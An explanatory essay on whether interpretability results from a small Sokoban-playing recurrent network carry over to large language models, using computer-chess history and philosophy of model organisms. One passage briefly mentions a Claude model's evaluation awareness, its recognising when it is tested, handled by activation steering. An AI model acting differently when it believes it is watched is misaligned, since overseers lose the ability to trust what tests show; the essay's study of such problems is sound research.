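# When findings about small game-playing networks generalize to frontier AI systems

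## What would it mean for a finding to generalize from a game network to a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Some of its most detailed results are about game networks, which are usually small and learn to play or predict a single game such as Sokoban, chess or Othello. The AI systems that people now use and worry about are mostly large language models, which produce text, and language model agents, which act over many steps and read the result of each action before choosing the next. Using a finding about one system (the source) to support a claim about another (the target) is an extrapolation, which can fail.

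In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on this game and found that its internal state contains its coming moves, up to about fifty steps ahead. Editing that state changed the network's action to match in about half of the cases. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot that developers use for long programming jobs. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly two million times as many as the Sokoban network. Does the Sokoban result give any reason to believe that Kimi K3 also holds a plan in its internal state?

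*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, warns that findings from toy models may not apply directly to large networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes the problem in statistical terms: researchers study individual networks, each with its own architecture, starting parameters and training data, but want to draw conclusions about a population of networks, and it is unclear what a representative sample of that population would look like. Trott is discussing generalization from one language model to another, which is a smaller step than generalizing from a Sokoban-playing network to a language model.

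### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a large arithmetic function. Its input is a set of numbers that describe the colours of the squares on a board, or the words of a prompt. In a series of stages called layers, the network multiplies these numbers by stored numbers, adds up the results and applies other simple operations. The numbers that come out represent a move or a word. The stored numbers, called parameters, are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from input to input.

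*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a network's parameters as implementing an algorithm that transforms activations step by step. No programmer writes that algorithm, so researchers have to work it out after training, and what they find can surprise them. For example, one small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) used a method built on Fourier transforms, whereas a person would probably add and carry.

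A recurrent network keeps an internal state and updates it by running the same layers repeatedly. The Sokoban network is recurrent. It has three main layers, runs them three times before each move and passes its state on to the next move. Language models usually use a different architecture, the transformer, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the text, an operation called attention draws in information from earlier positions.

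Training also comes in two main forms. In next-token training, the network predicts the next token of existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a numerical reward, and the procedure makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The Sokoban network lost 0.1 points per step, gained 1 for each box it placed on a target, and gained 10 for finishing the level. This kind of training, which researchers call "model-free", doesn't directly reward planning or give the network a built-in simulator of the game.

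### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a second, much simpler model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the fact can be read from the activations, but the network may not use it.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of information that can be read from a network's activations but that the network doesn't appear to need for its task. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the network must supply the right closing bracket. Probes could recover the depth of nesting from the activations. In the string ([{}]), for example, depth runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. But when the researchers deleted the part of the activations that carried depth, accuracy on the harder versions of the task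 did not fall. When they instead blocked attention from each closing bracket to its matching opener, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

Both of these edits are causal interventions, in which the researcher changes something inside the network and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Sharma and colleagues also used a variant called activation patching, where they ran the network on a corrupted input, replaced one activation with its value from a run on the intact input, and checked whether the correct answer came back. Patching just after the second layer's attention step restored the answer fully, while patching before it had no effect, which places the crucial look-up in that step.

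Even here, the depth information may still be used. Further interventions in the same study suggested that it helps determine where attention goes, so deleting it at one point may have come too late, or in the wrong place, to matter. Interventions can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that a network uses information when it doesn't. In the Sokoban work, edits that were too strong made the network act at random.

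Information that a network doesn't use often enters with the input. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. Probes could still distinguish past from present with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Much of this information came from the ready-made numerical representations of words that the networks started with. When networks started with random representations instead, probe accuracy was only 60 to 63 percent.

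The same gap shows up in full-scale language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes of Qwen3 14B could often recover which category a concept belongs to, but editing that information only weakly controlled the words the model predicted. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) looks for such a gap in agents, between the action values that probes can read and the actions the agents take. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes encoding evidence, which shows what information is present, from causal evidence, which shows what information the model uses. Encoding evidence alone is a weak basis for extrapolation, however similar the target model is to the one studied.

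### Plans and search

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan in the Sokoban network as a sequence of future actions. The network represents a plan causally if a simple probe can read those actions from its state and changing the state changes the actions accordingly. Search is a stronger notion that means generating several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the best.

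A network could have a plan without searching for one, like a commuter who drives a memorised route to work. Training might give it parameters that turn a board directly into a single route, square by square, without ever representing a competing route. Once the route has settled, a probe would give the same reading on this network as on one that had compared ten routes and kept the best. To tell the two networks apart, researchers need evidence of the rejected routes and of the mechanism that ranks them.

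Even in a small network, it is hard to establish whether search is taking place. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value in their Sokoban network, did not find one, and concluded, with stated low confidence, that the network does not search. A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the same network's parameters and described a process resembling search from both ends of the route at once. The network is therefore a good example of one that represents a plan, but whether it searches is disputed.

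The word "planning" is a further problem because the two literatures use it differently. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a Sokoban agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) study latent planning, which a language model does in its activations without writing it out. They say a model plans if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" is coming. Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represent "accountant", and switching these features off made the models less likely to choose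 "an" correctly.

Their definition deliberately excludes mere predictability. If a network prints 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could read its later outputs many steps ahead, but the network isn't planning. However, the definition doesn't require a sequence of actions or any evaluation of consequences. A Sokoban agent and a language model could each pass the test for planning used in its own literature and still have very little in common internally.

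### How the two systems differ

Kimi K3 is useful for comparison because Moonshot has published its parameters and much about its design. Moonshot says the successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same model after a larger round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. The sources for these two models don't give the amount of training text, but Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for an earlier model in the series.

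| | Sokoban network | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.29 million parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion active at a time |
| Architecture | Recurrent, with a state laid out like the board | Transformer-style layers over a sequence of tokens |
| Training data | 900,000 generated levels of one puzzle | Text on the scale of trillions of tokens, then practice tasks |
| Objective | Reward for solving levels quickly | Next-token prediction, then reward on many kinds of task |
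| Task | Four possible moves on a fully visible 10×10 grid | Open-ended work with text, images and software |
| Written reasoning | None | Can write out intermediate steps |

Size is the most striking difference in the table, but it may not be the most important. A larger network may have room for mechanisms that a small one lacks, or it may solve the same problem differently, and we can't tell which from the ratio of their parameter counts.

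Architecture more directly affects what researchers can find. In the Sokoban network, each square of the board has its own activations, which can indicate which way a box will leave that square. This gives researchers an obvious place to look for a plan, whereas a programming task has no such grid. But recurrent networks and transformers differ less than they used to. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that three of every four attention layers in the model keep a fixed-size memory and update it as they process text, which is a recurrent design.

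The training objectives have also become more similar. The Sokoban network was trained only to pursue reward, and current language-model agents are trained to pursue reward as well as predict text, which makes them a closer match than a model that only predicts text. But they still start from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it containing plans that people made, whereas the Sokoban network had no plans to copy.

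The last row may matter most for planning. The Sokoban network can keep a plan only in its activations, whereas a language model can also write one down. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits some of the recent gains in mathematics and software engineering to models that generate intermediate steps before a final answer. Such a model might plan very well while its activations at any one moment hold only the next small piece of the plan, because it can reread the rest in the text it has written.

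### Five kinds of claim

Whether the Sokoban result "generalizes" to a language model agent has no single answer, because the result can support at least five different claims:

1. Possibility: model-free training can produce a network that holds a plan.
2. Method: probing followed by intervention can find such a plan.
3. Representation: a network can encode its future actions in a form that a simple probe can read and an edit can change.
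4. Algorithm: the network builds its plan by extending paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
5. Prevalence: networks trained in this way usually have these properties.

Different kinds of findings need different evidence to carry over. One good example is enough to show that something is possible, and Bush and colleagues claim only that when they present the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents "can learn to plan". For language models, the example refutes the general objection that reward could never produce a plan without a built-in simulator. It doesn't establish how likely a particular agent is to have a plan. Anyone who wants to extend the possibility to language models has to argue that each feature the Sokoban network relied on, such as its board-shaped state, is either present in language models or unnecessary for planning.

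A method carries over if it gives correct answers on the target system, which researchers can check by trying it on cases where they already know the answer. Bush and colleagues choose concepts that a planner would need, probe for them, watch the plan form, and then intervene. The first step is the most likely to fail on a new system. In Sokoban, the right concepts are easy to identify, since the direction in which a box will leave a square is an obvious thing to look for. It is much less obvious what to look for in an agent that is halfway through repairing a database. If the probes found nothing there, the reason could be that the researchers chose the wrong concepts.

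To extend a claim about representation from a game network to a language model, researchers need encoding and causal evidence from the language model, or a strong reason to expect both kinds of training to favour the same format. Claims about algorithms require more evidence, because two networks can represent the same plan but arrive at it by different steps. Evidence that a language model holds a plan therefore does not show how the model arrived at it. Researchers would have to trace the steps in the language model, as Taufeeque and colleagues traced the Sokoban plan through the game network's parameters in their 2025 paper.

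Judging how prevalent a mechanism is requires a sample of networks. The 2025 Sokoban paper analyses one network closely and reports that the main results hold in four more that differ in their random starting point. That is decent evidence about Sokoban networks of this design and almost none about anything else. Trott's own experiment used a broader sample of 36 small language models, with nine random starts at each of four sizes, and tracked a simple component that attends to the previous token. The component emerged at about the same stage of training across the models, after roughly a thousand steps, but its position varied considerably more. Closely related models can therefore share the timing of a mechanism without sharing its location, so a claim about prevalence has to specify which property it concerns.

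## Why do researchers study small networks that play games?

Games became a test problem for machine intelligence before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces the interest to Alan Turing, who in 1946 gave a chess-playing computer as an example of a "thinking" machine. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013), Newborn, a chess programmer and tournament organiser, recalls that the pioneers wanted a problem for studying how intelligent computers could be, and "backed into chess".

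In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He thought chess was suitable because its moves and goal are sharply defined, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. People also believed that chess required thought. Shannon argued that if a machine played it well, they would have to either admit that machines could think or narrow what they meant by thinking.

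### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, according to John McCarthy, a founder of AI. Drosophila is the fruit fly on which Thomas Hunt Morgan did much of the early work in genetics. In the mid-1960s, Kronrod was using scarce computer time at a Moscow physics institute to play chess against a Stanford University program that McCarthy had worked on. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) thought Kronrod may have made the remark to defend himself against physicists who wanted the computer for their own work.

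McCarthy used the comparison against people who urged him to work on something practical. He imagined a critic telling Morgan to study heredity in elephants because they are far more useful than fruit flies. Morgan could have answered that flies produce a new generation in two weeks, live by the thousand in a bottle and cost little to feed. That answer works only if heredity is similar enough in flies and elephants.

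Computer chess did not go the way McCarthy hoped, largely because of an algorithm called minimax. A minimax program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores each final position, for example by counting 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen, then works backwards, assuming each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose the replies to move A lead to scores of +3 and −5, and the replies to move B lead to +1 and 0. The program plays B, because the opponent's best reply would lead to a score of 0 after B but −5 after A.

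No computer can follow every line of play to the end of a chess game, because with about 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns in a typical game, there are more than 10^130 lines. Shannon therefore distinguished brute-force programs, which examine every line to a limited depth, from selective programs, which follow only promising lines, as people do. He preferred selective programs but described only the brute-force kind in detail. Brute force was easy to program and reliable, and it improved whenever computers got faster. After a brute-force program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

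Ensmenger argues that the culture around chess mattered as much as the algorithm. Chess already had a notation for recording games, a numerical rating system and a calendar of tournaments, so programmers could show steady progress when much of AI could not. But tournaments rewarded winning, and programs won by searching deeply. He thinks this drew researchers away from methods that would have been useful on other problems, and that computer chess produced little fundamental theory. He compares it with genetics, where using the fruit fly favoured the study of inheritance and led researchers to neglect embryology.

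Ensmenger also suggests that AI might have developed very differently if researchers had chosen Go, which has too many possible moves for brute force. When he wrote, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs. A few years later AlphaGo, which used neural networks to guide its search, beat one of the world's best players, and the Computer History Museum treats the win as a sign of the shift to deep learning. This partly supports his suggestion, although researchers in the 1970s would have lacked the computing power to train such networks for any game.

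IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by examining 200 million positions per second. A month later, in *AI as Sport* (1997), McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for racing: there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He listed abilities that human players have and that programs had dropped or never acquired. People consider only a few moves, recognise a bad move when it comes up again in a similar position, and split the board into regions and think about each separately. He predicted that on a board 32 squares wide, people would play almost as well as before, while programs would be unable to search deeply. He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computation so that programmers would have to work on these abilities.

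The chess programmer Anthony Cozzie, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, thought McCarthy had the comparison backwards. On the usual theory, a human player matches the position against several hundred thousand remembered ones, which takes the brain far more computation than a program's search. Cozzie may be right about efficiency, but his argument doesn't address McCarthy's other complaint, that the field had learned less than it could have.

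### From building players to dissecting them

McCarthy could criticise Deep Blue's method because engineers had written it, whereas AlphaZero, a later program, learned its method by playing chess against itself. In a *Science* editorial about AlphaZero, Kasparov maintained that chess was still "a laboratory of cognition" even though people could no longer compete with machines. Interpretability researchers can take a trained network apart to find out how it works, and the network doesn't need to win tournaments to be useful to them. This work is closer to Morgan's research on flies than most computer chess was.

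Ensmenger's point still applies, though, because the choice of game affects which mechanisms a network is likely to learn. In chess, Othello and Sokoban, the player sees the whole board and knows what each move will do. A language model agent often has to open a file to find out what is in it, and some of its actions have effects it couldn't predict. A network trained only on these games never needs to gather information, so it is unlikely to learn a mechanism for planning how to gather it.

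Researchers accept this limitation because game networks are easy to work with. The rules of the game are known, so a computer can generate as many positions as researchers want and label each one with facts such as which squares are occupied. Researchers need those labels to train probes.

Researchers can also check the quality of a move. In Sokoban, a program can replay a solution and confirm that every box reaches a target. In chess, exact answers are available only for positions with few pieces, but a strong engine gives a good approximation for the rest. So when researchers edit a network's activations and its play changes, they can find out whether the new moves are worse or just different.

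Researchers have full access to the weights (parameters) of small game-playing networks, but this is less of an advantage than it used to be. Although outside researchers can't inspect the weights of the leading closed models, companies such as Moonshot publish theirs, and *On Model Organisms* lists Chinese models among the testbeds for interpretability research. Small networks are still much easier to run. The Sokoban network from the previous section takes up about five megabytes, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs a cluster of expensive chips.

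For studying generalization, the most useful advantage of small networks may be that researchers can retrain them. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated a result by training from new random starting points. Researchers could also change the reward or the board size and see whether the same plan representation appears. Almost nobody can afford to train a frontier language model several times to answer such questions.

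### How biologists choose an organism

Biologists often say they chose a species because it was convenient. Dietrich, Ankeny and colleagues, in *How to choose your research organism* (2020), consider that word too vague. They started with more than 160 articles citing the physiologist August Krogh's principle that, for many problems, there is an animal in which the problem can be studied most conveniently. From these articles, interviews and laboratory visits, they identified twenty criteria for choosing an organism and grouped them into five clusters. All five have rough counterparts in research on game-playing networks.

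| Cluster | Example from biology | Counterpart for game networks |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Translucent embryos let researchers watch cells divide | Activations laid out like the board let researchers look for a plan square by square |
| Tractability | Fruit flies breed quickly in the laboratory | Small networks train quickly |
| Resourcing | Fly researchers share manuals and databases | Researchers share code, trained networks and earlier findings |
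| Economies | In 2019 the University of Michigan charged $0.44 a day to keep a mouse and $17.42 to keep a pig | Experiments need little computing power |
| Promise | Results in mice may lead to treatments for people | Results in game networks may help to explain language models |

Only two of the twenty criteria, comparative potential and translational potential, directly concern what researchers can learn about other species from an organism. Most of the rest concern whether the work is feasible, affordable or welcome to colleagues. An organism that is excellent for one purpose can also be bad for another. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a standard organism in genetics, but its tiny cells and tough, pressurised skin make electrical recording difficult. Similarly, researchers can't use a Sokoban network to study how written reasoning affects a plan, because the network doesn't produce any text.

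Popularity can then lead to more popularity. Ankeny and Leonelli, in *Model Organisms* (2020), describe how biologists have built conferences, databases and centres that distribute standard stocks around a handful of species. They call this arrangement a repertoire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains that the term covers the material and social conditions that let a short collaboration grow into a stable research community, including long-term funding and a habit of sharing materials freely. Successful results attract more people and money, and the money pays for better tools, which make further results easier to get. Fruit flies, for example, are informative partly because generations of biologists have built up the resources for studying them.

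This has happened on a small scale in interpretability, where Taufeeque and colleagues built on their own earlier work on the Sokoban network when they revised their view of search in it. They would have been much less likely to make that correction if they had studied a different network for each paper. The drawback, as Dietrich and colleagues note for biology, is that a well-known organism can "corner the market", so that researchers stop looking for better ones.

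Kaplan (2025), in *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience*, draws the harsher conclusion that many animal studies in neuroscience provide a weak basis for extrapolation. Neuroscientists study other animals largely to learn about the human brain and nervous systems in general, which requires the animals to be representative. But they mostly choose animals for cost, convenience and historical habit. The problem is worst when neuroscientists adopt a species from another field, where it proved useful for something else and already had methods and facilities built around it.

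People treated chess as a test of human intellect, then programmers used it to test search algorithms, and now interpretability researchers use it to study what networks learn. Its success in each role gave people a reason to try it in the next, but that success was never evidence that a chess network resembles a language model.

Kaplan's criticism applies fully to claims about how common a mechanism is, but hardly at all to claims that a mechanism is possible, because one convenient example is enough to show that. Some cases fall in between, where a finding from a convenient organism turns out to be general. Krogh worked on tortoises because their windpipe divides high in the neck, which let him measure each lung separately. Physiologists later extended to mammals his account of how gases pass through the lungs, although nothing about the tortoises alone guaranteed that it would apply more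 widely.

### The dispute over toy models

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much effort should go into toy models, which are small networks trained on simplified tasks. Supporters argue that an explanation of a small network can be nearly complete. In a large language model, many mechanisms share the same activations, and an explanation that fits one narrow set of prompts may fail on others because mechanisms the researchers overlooked become active. A Sokoban network only plays Sokoban, so researchers can test an explanation across the full range of levels it was trained on.

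A large model is very hard to explain completely. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* records a dialogue between researchers when GPT-4 was the leading model. One participant roughly estimated that an explanation accounting for less than 98 percent of GPT-4's performance at predicting text would describe a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The missing 2 percent could contain everything that made GPT-4 more capable, and so perhaps everything that made it more dangerous. The other participant's best example was an explanation of a single component of GPT-2 Small, a far smaller model. Researchers could account for 77 percent of that component's effect with a loose description and 30 to 40 percent with a more specific one.

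The other participant doubted that researchers would need to explain that much. GPT-4 might differ from GPT-3.5 mainly in a few crucial places, and then explaining those would be enough. Both positions seem reasonable, but for different purposes. Researchers would need a nearly complete explanation to rule out a hidden plan anywhere in a model, but not to recognise a common kind of plan when it appears.

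Completeness is no longer the main goal of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

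In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of researchers at Anthropic who wanted to deal with a Claude model's evaluation awareness, its recognition that it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations, worked better than more complex methods. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully. By July 2025 the hope was more modest, and Nanda told Wiblin in an interview that identifying 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would be a real help if other safety methods filled the gaps.

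In its statement, the team accepts research driven by curiosity, but advises researchers to start it in a clearly useful setting, set a time limit, and then validate what they find on a proxy task. The team warns that without such checks, exploratory work can get stuck on unproductive tangents. By these standards, a board game is hard to justify as a starting point unless its results lead to something that works on a language model.

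One reply, in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. This is true, but the sample is selective, because people have forgotten the many curious researchers whose work led nowhere.

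In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh makes a more specific objection. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and a pragmatic researcher must compare them with less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals. Yogesh argues that only projects that beat those simpler methods will survive, whether or not they produce any understanding. Researchers who pursue both understanding and better results will come to favor results because they are measurable, so Yogesh advises committing to one goal.

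This closely resembles McCarthy's complaint that chess tournaments gave programmers a clear measure of success and so led them to drop ideas that might have taught them more. An important difference is that a good proxy task measures something researchers want from language models, while a chess rating measured only chess. McCarthy's complaint would have been much weaker if brute force had solved the problems he cared about.

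Researchers also don't have to choose as sharply as Yogesh suggests, at least with game networks. They could apply the procedure that worked in Sokoban to a language model with published weights and test whether the probes predict an agent's next several actions better than its written reasoning does. If the written reasoning predicted them just as well, the pragmatists would have a good argument for leaving the probes out.

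## What justifies an inference from one organism to another?

Morgan's group studied heredity in fruit flies but applied its findings to moths, pigeons, cats, silkworms, rabbits and several kinds of plant. Levy and Currie (2015), in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, know of no text in which the group said exactly how far the results should reach, though it seems to have had in mind perhaps all sexually reproducing species. The group was largely right about the basic mechanisms of heredity, but philosophers of biology still disagree about what justified the inference.

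The disagreement matters for game networks because some of the proposed answers depend on evolution. If findings about flies apply to cats only because the two share an ancestor, we need some other reason to extrapolate from a Sokoban network to a language model.

### Organisms as representations

*What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) treats a model organism as a representation of other organisms. Its representational scope is the range of organisms researchers expect the results to apply to, from a single species to all living things. Its representational target is the phenomenon they use it to study. When physiologists used frogs to study breathing, for example, the target was respiration and the scope was mammals.

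Ankeny and Leonelli call most laboratory species "experimental organisms" rather than "model organisms". Researchers choose an experimental organism to answer a particular question, and the findings may apply only to that species. Findings from a model organism apply to a wide range of species, and researchers use it to study how the whole organism works, including its genetics, development and physiology. By this standard, a Sokoban network is at most an experimental organism, because researchers use it to study one ability.

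Specifying scope and target still helps make a vague claim precise. Someone who says that we can learn about planning in AI from Sokoban networks might mean that other networks trained only by reward can hold a plan, or that language model agents search through alternatives. The first claim has a narrower scope and a less demanding target, so strong evidence for it may be only weak evidence for the second.

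Stating a scope doesn't justify it, though. Ankeny and Leonelli accept that claims about scope often rest on an assumption that the research project itself doesn't test. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, agrees that organisms are representations but thinks Ankeny and Leonelli leave justification mostly unexplored. Sartori wants researchers to specify a "key", a rule that translates a property of the source into the property they claim for the target.

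Some keys are scaling rules. To convert a mouse's dose of a drug to a person's, a researcher might multiply by the ratio of their body weights. Other keys match parts by function. Flies and vertebrates both have proteins that fold their DNA into separate regions, but the main protein for this job in vertebrates appears at only 28 percent of the boundaries between regions in flies, where other proteins are probably more important. A researcher would be wrong to assume that the same protein matters equally in both, but could still learn something about people from the fly by matching proteins by function.

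Inferences from game networks to language model agents are hard to justify because someone has to say what in the agent corresponds to Sokoban's squares and boxes before anyone can check the claim. Sartori separates these two steps. A key translates findings about the source into claims about the target, and only evidence from outside the source can show that those claims are correct.

### Specimens and theoretical models

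Levy and Currie think it is a mistake to treat model organisms as the same kind of thing as the models that theorists build. On their view, a fruit fly is a sample from a larger class, and researchers extrapolate from it much as a pollster extrapolates from the people polled. They contrast this with the work of the mathematician Vito Volterra.

During the First World War fishing in the Adriatic almost stopped, and the marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona found that predators afterwards made up a larger share of the fish. To explain this, Volterra wrote V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators, and assumed that they change as follows:

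dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Prey multiply at rate r, and predators catch them at a rate equal to a times the product of the two populations. Predators convert their catch into offspring with efficiency b and die at rate m. Both populations cycle around fixed averages, m/(ab) for prey and r/a for predators. Fishing that removes both at rate f changes the averages to (m + f)/(ab) for prey and (r − f)/a for predators, which means more prey and fewer predators. When fishing stops, the predators gain, as D'Ancona had observed.

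Volterra had chosen every term, so he knew which feature produced the result: prey feed the growth of predators, and predators hold back the growth of prey. He then had to argue that real fish had this feature too. Morgan had no such list of features for the fly, so he needed a different kind of support. Levy and Currie describe three ways to get it:

- Researchers can look for the finding in the target directly. The source has then told them what to look for but is not evidence about the target.
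- They can rely on shared ancestry. Nobody has measured the metabolism of a live colossal squid, which weighs about half a ton and lives in the deep sea. Rosa and Seibel estimated it from smaller squid in the same family, and concluded that the animal needs little food and probably waits for its prey instead of chasing it.
- They can rely on what Levy and Currie call circumstantial evidence, which is knowledge that source and target are alike in some broad respects that make a more specific likeness probable.

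Game networks and language models share some training methods and parts of their design, but they have no common ancestor in the biological sense. Anyone extrapolating between them has to rely mainly on circumstantial evidence or check whether the finding holds in the language model.

Levy and Currie also mention a use of organisms that suits game networks better. In 1977 Wade bred flour beetles under several regimes, some favouring selection between groups and others selection between individuals. Ratcliff and colleagues later selected yeast for larger size until it formed clumps of many cells. Both studies used the organisms as theoretical models of what selection can do, not mainly to learn about beetles or yeast. The Sokoban network can likewise serve as a theoretical model of what reward can do.

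Sartori objects that specimens and theoretical models differ only in degree. Theorists don't always understand their own models. Physicists, for example, took 200 years to realise that Newtonian models can behave randomly. Volterra also needed background knowledge about real fish before he could treat his equations as a good analogy. Both points seem right, and neural networks illustrate them. Researchers can read every parameter of a network they build, as Volterra could with his equations, but they have to discover its mechanism by experiment, as Morgan did with flies. Whichever side is right about the word "model", researchers need evidence from outside the source.

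### Instruments and carriers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcel Weber puts less weight on what model organisms represent and values them as instruments for causal inference, because breeding and standardisation let biologists change one thing at a time and see what it causes. He also stresses "preparative experimentation", which produces techniques for later work. Fly geneticists, for example, developed a way to clone a stretch of DNA when they knew only its location on a chromosome. Levy and Currie add the example of a tool for switching on a chosen gene in a chosen tissue, which biologists first used in flies and now also use in frogs, zebrafish and mice.

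Weber's view explains how a method can be worth using in other systems even when the original finding doesn't hold there. Probing for a plan and then editing it might work in a language model whose plans look nothing like those of the Sokoban network. The view is less helpful for claims about mechanisms. A controlled experiment can establish what causes what in a fly, but a biologist still needs a reason to think the same is true of a cat.

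Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2025), in *Representing with model organisms*, try to reconcile the two sides. They argue that an organism is a "carrier" of models rather than a model itself. Researchers select part of the organism, such as a mechanism in certain cells, interpret it in terms of a theory, and use the result to represent something similar in other organisms. A single organism can carry many models. In *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms* (2026), the same philosophers argue that this versatility is what makes model organisms special.

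On this view, the Sokoban network provides one model of how a plan is stored and another of how a plan grows, and researchers can extrapolate either one separately without comparing the whole network with a whole language model. But a property is often hard to separate from everything around it, a difficulty Sartori raises about organisms. The Sokoban network develops its plan by running the same layers repeatedly, so a model of the plan that left out the repetition might not describe a mechanism that works.

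### Exemplars, surrogates and Krogh organisms

The biologist Jessica Bolker distinguished two ways an organism can represent others. An exemplar stands for a whole class, as the zebrafish does for the embryonic development of vertebrates. A surrogate stands in for one particular target, as a mouse does for a human patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that a surrogate has to respond to manipulation as its target would, but only in the process under study. An exemplar doesn't have to, but using one raises the question of whether a single species can fairly represent an entire lineage.

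Using a Sokoban network as an exemplar of networks trained by reward would require evidence from a varied sample of such networks. Using it as a surrogate for one particular language model agent would instead require evidence that the two respond in the same way to the same interventions, and a survey of other game networks would be irrelevant.

Biomedical researchers often choose surrogates for their symptoms, even when the cause of the disease is unknown. In schizophrenia research, for instance, they study poor working memory in animals because they can measure it across species. This can be productive, but it is risky because two animals can have the same symptom for different reasons. Likewise, a game network and a language model might both avoid a dead end ten steps ahead, one by using a stored plan and the other by detecting a familiar kind of mistake.

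Researchers choose Krogh organisms, by contrast, for an unusual feature. The squid *Loligo* has an exceptionally thick nerve fibre, the giant axon, which made it much easier to hold the voltage across the cell membrane steady and measure the resulting currents. Working mainly on this axon, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed in 1952 that a nerve impulse arises as the membrane's permeability to sodium and to potassium rises and falls in turn.

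The Stanford Encyclopedia says that Krogh organisms usually don't serve as a basis for generalisation, yet Hodgkin and Huxley's result from the squid giant axon became one of the most celebrated in neuroscience. The reason to expect other nerves to work the same way came from earlier experiments, not from the size of the axon. In those experiments, changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects in cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans, algae and the hearts of mammals. Even with that evidence, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote only that the basic mechanism "may be the same". Levy and Currie use the case as their main example of circumstantial evidence.

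Interpretability researchers could similarly run a crude test on many networks, including language models. For example, they could check whether disturbing a network's internal state early in a task changes its actions much later. If the results were similar across networks, it would be more credible that a detailed account of the Sokoban network applies to the others. The Sokoban network is unusual in that its state is laid out like a board, but this would then be no more of an obstacle to generalizing than the unusual thickness of the squid's axon.

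### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in the book *Across the Boundaries*, calls it simple induction to assume that a finding carries over unless there is some reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this policy would, absurdly, make extrapolation easier to justify when researchers know less about the two systems, because they would know of fewer differences between them.

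Trying to justify an inference by checking that source and target are alike in the respects that matter leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers study rats because they can't do the same experiments on people. But to show that rats are a good guide to people, they seem to need to know already how the process works in people, and that knowledge would make the rat study unnecessary.

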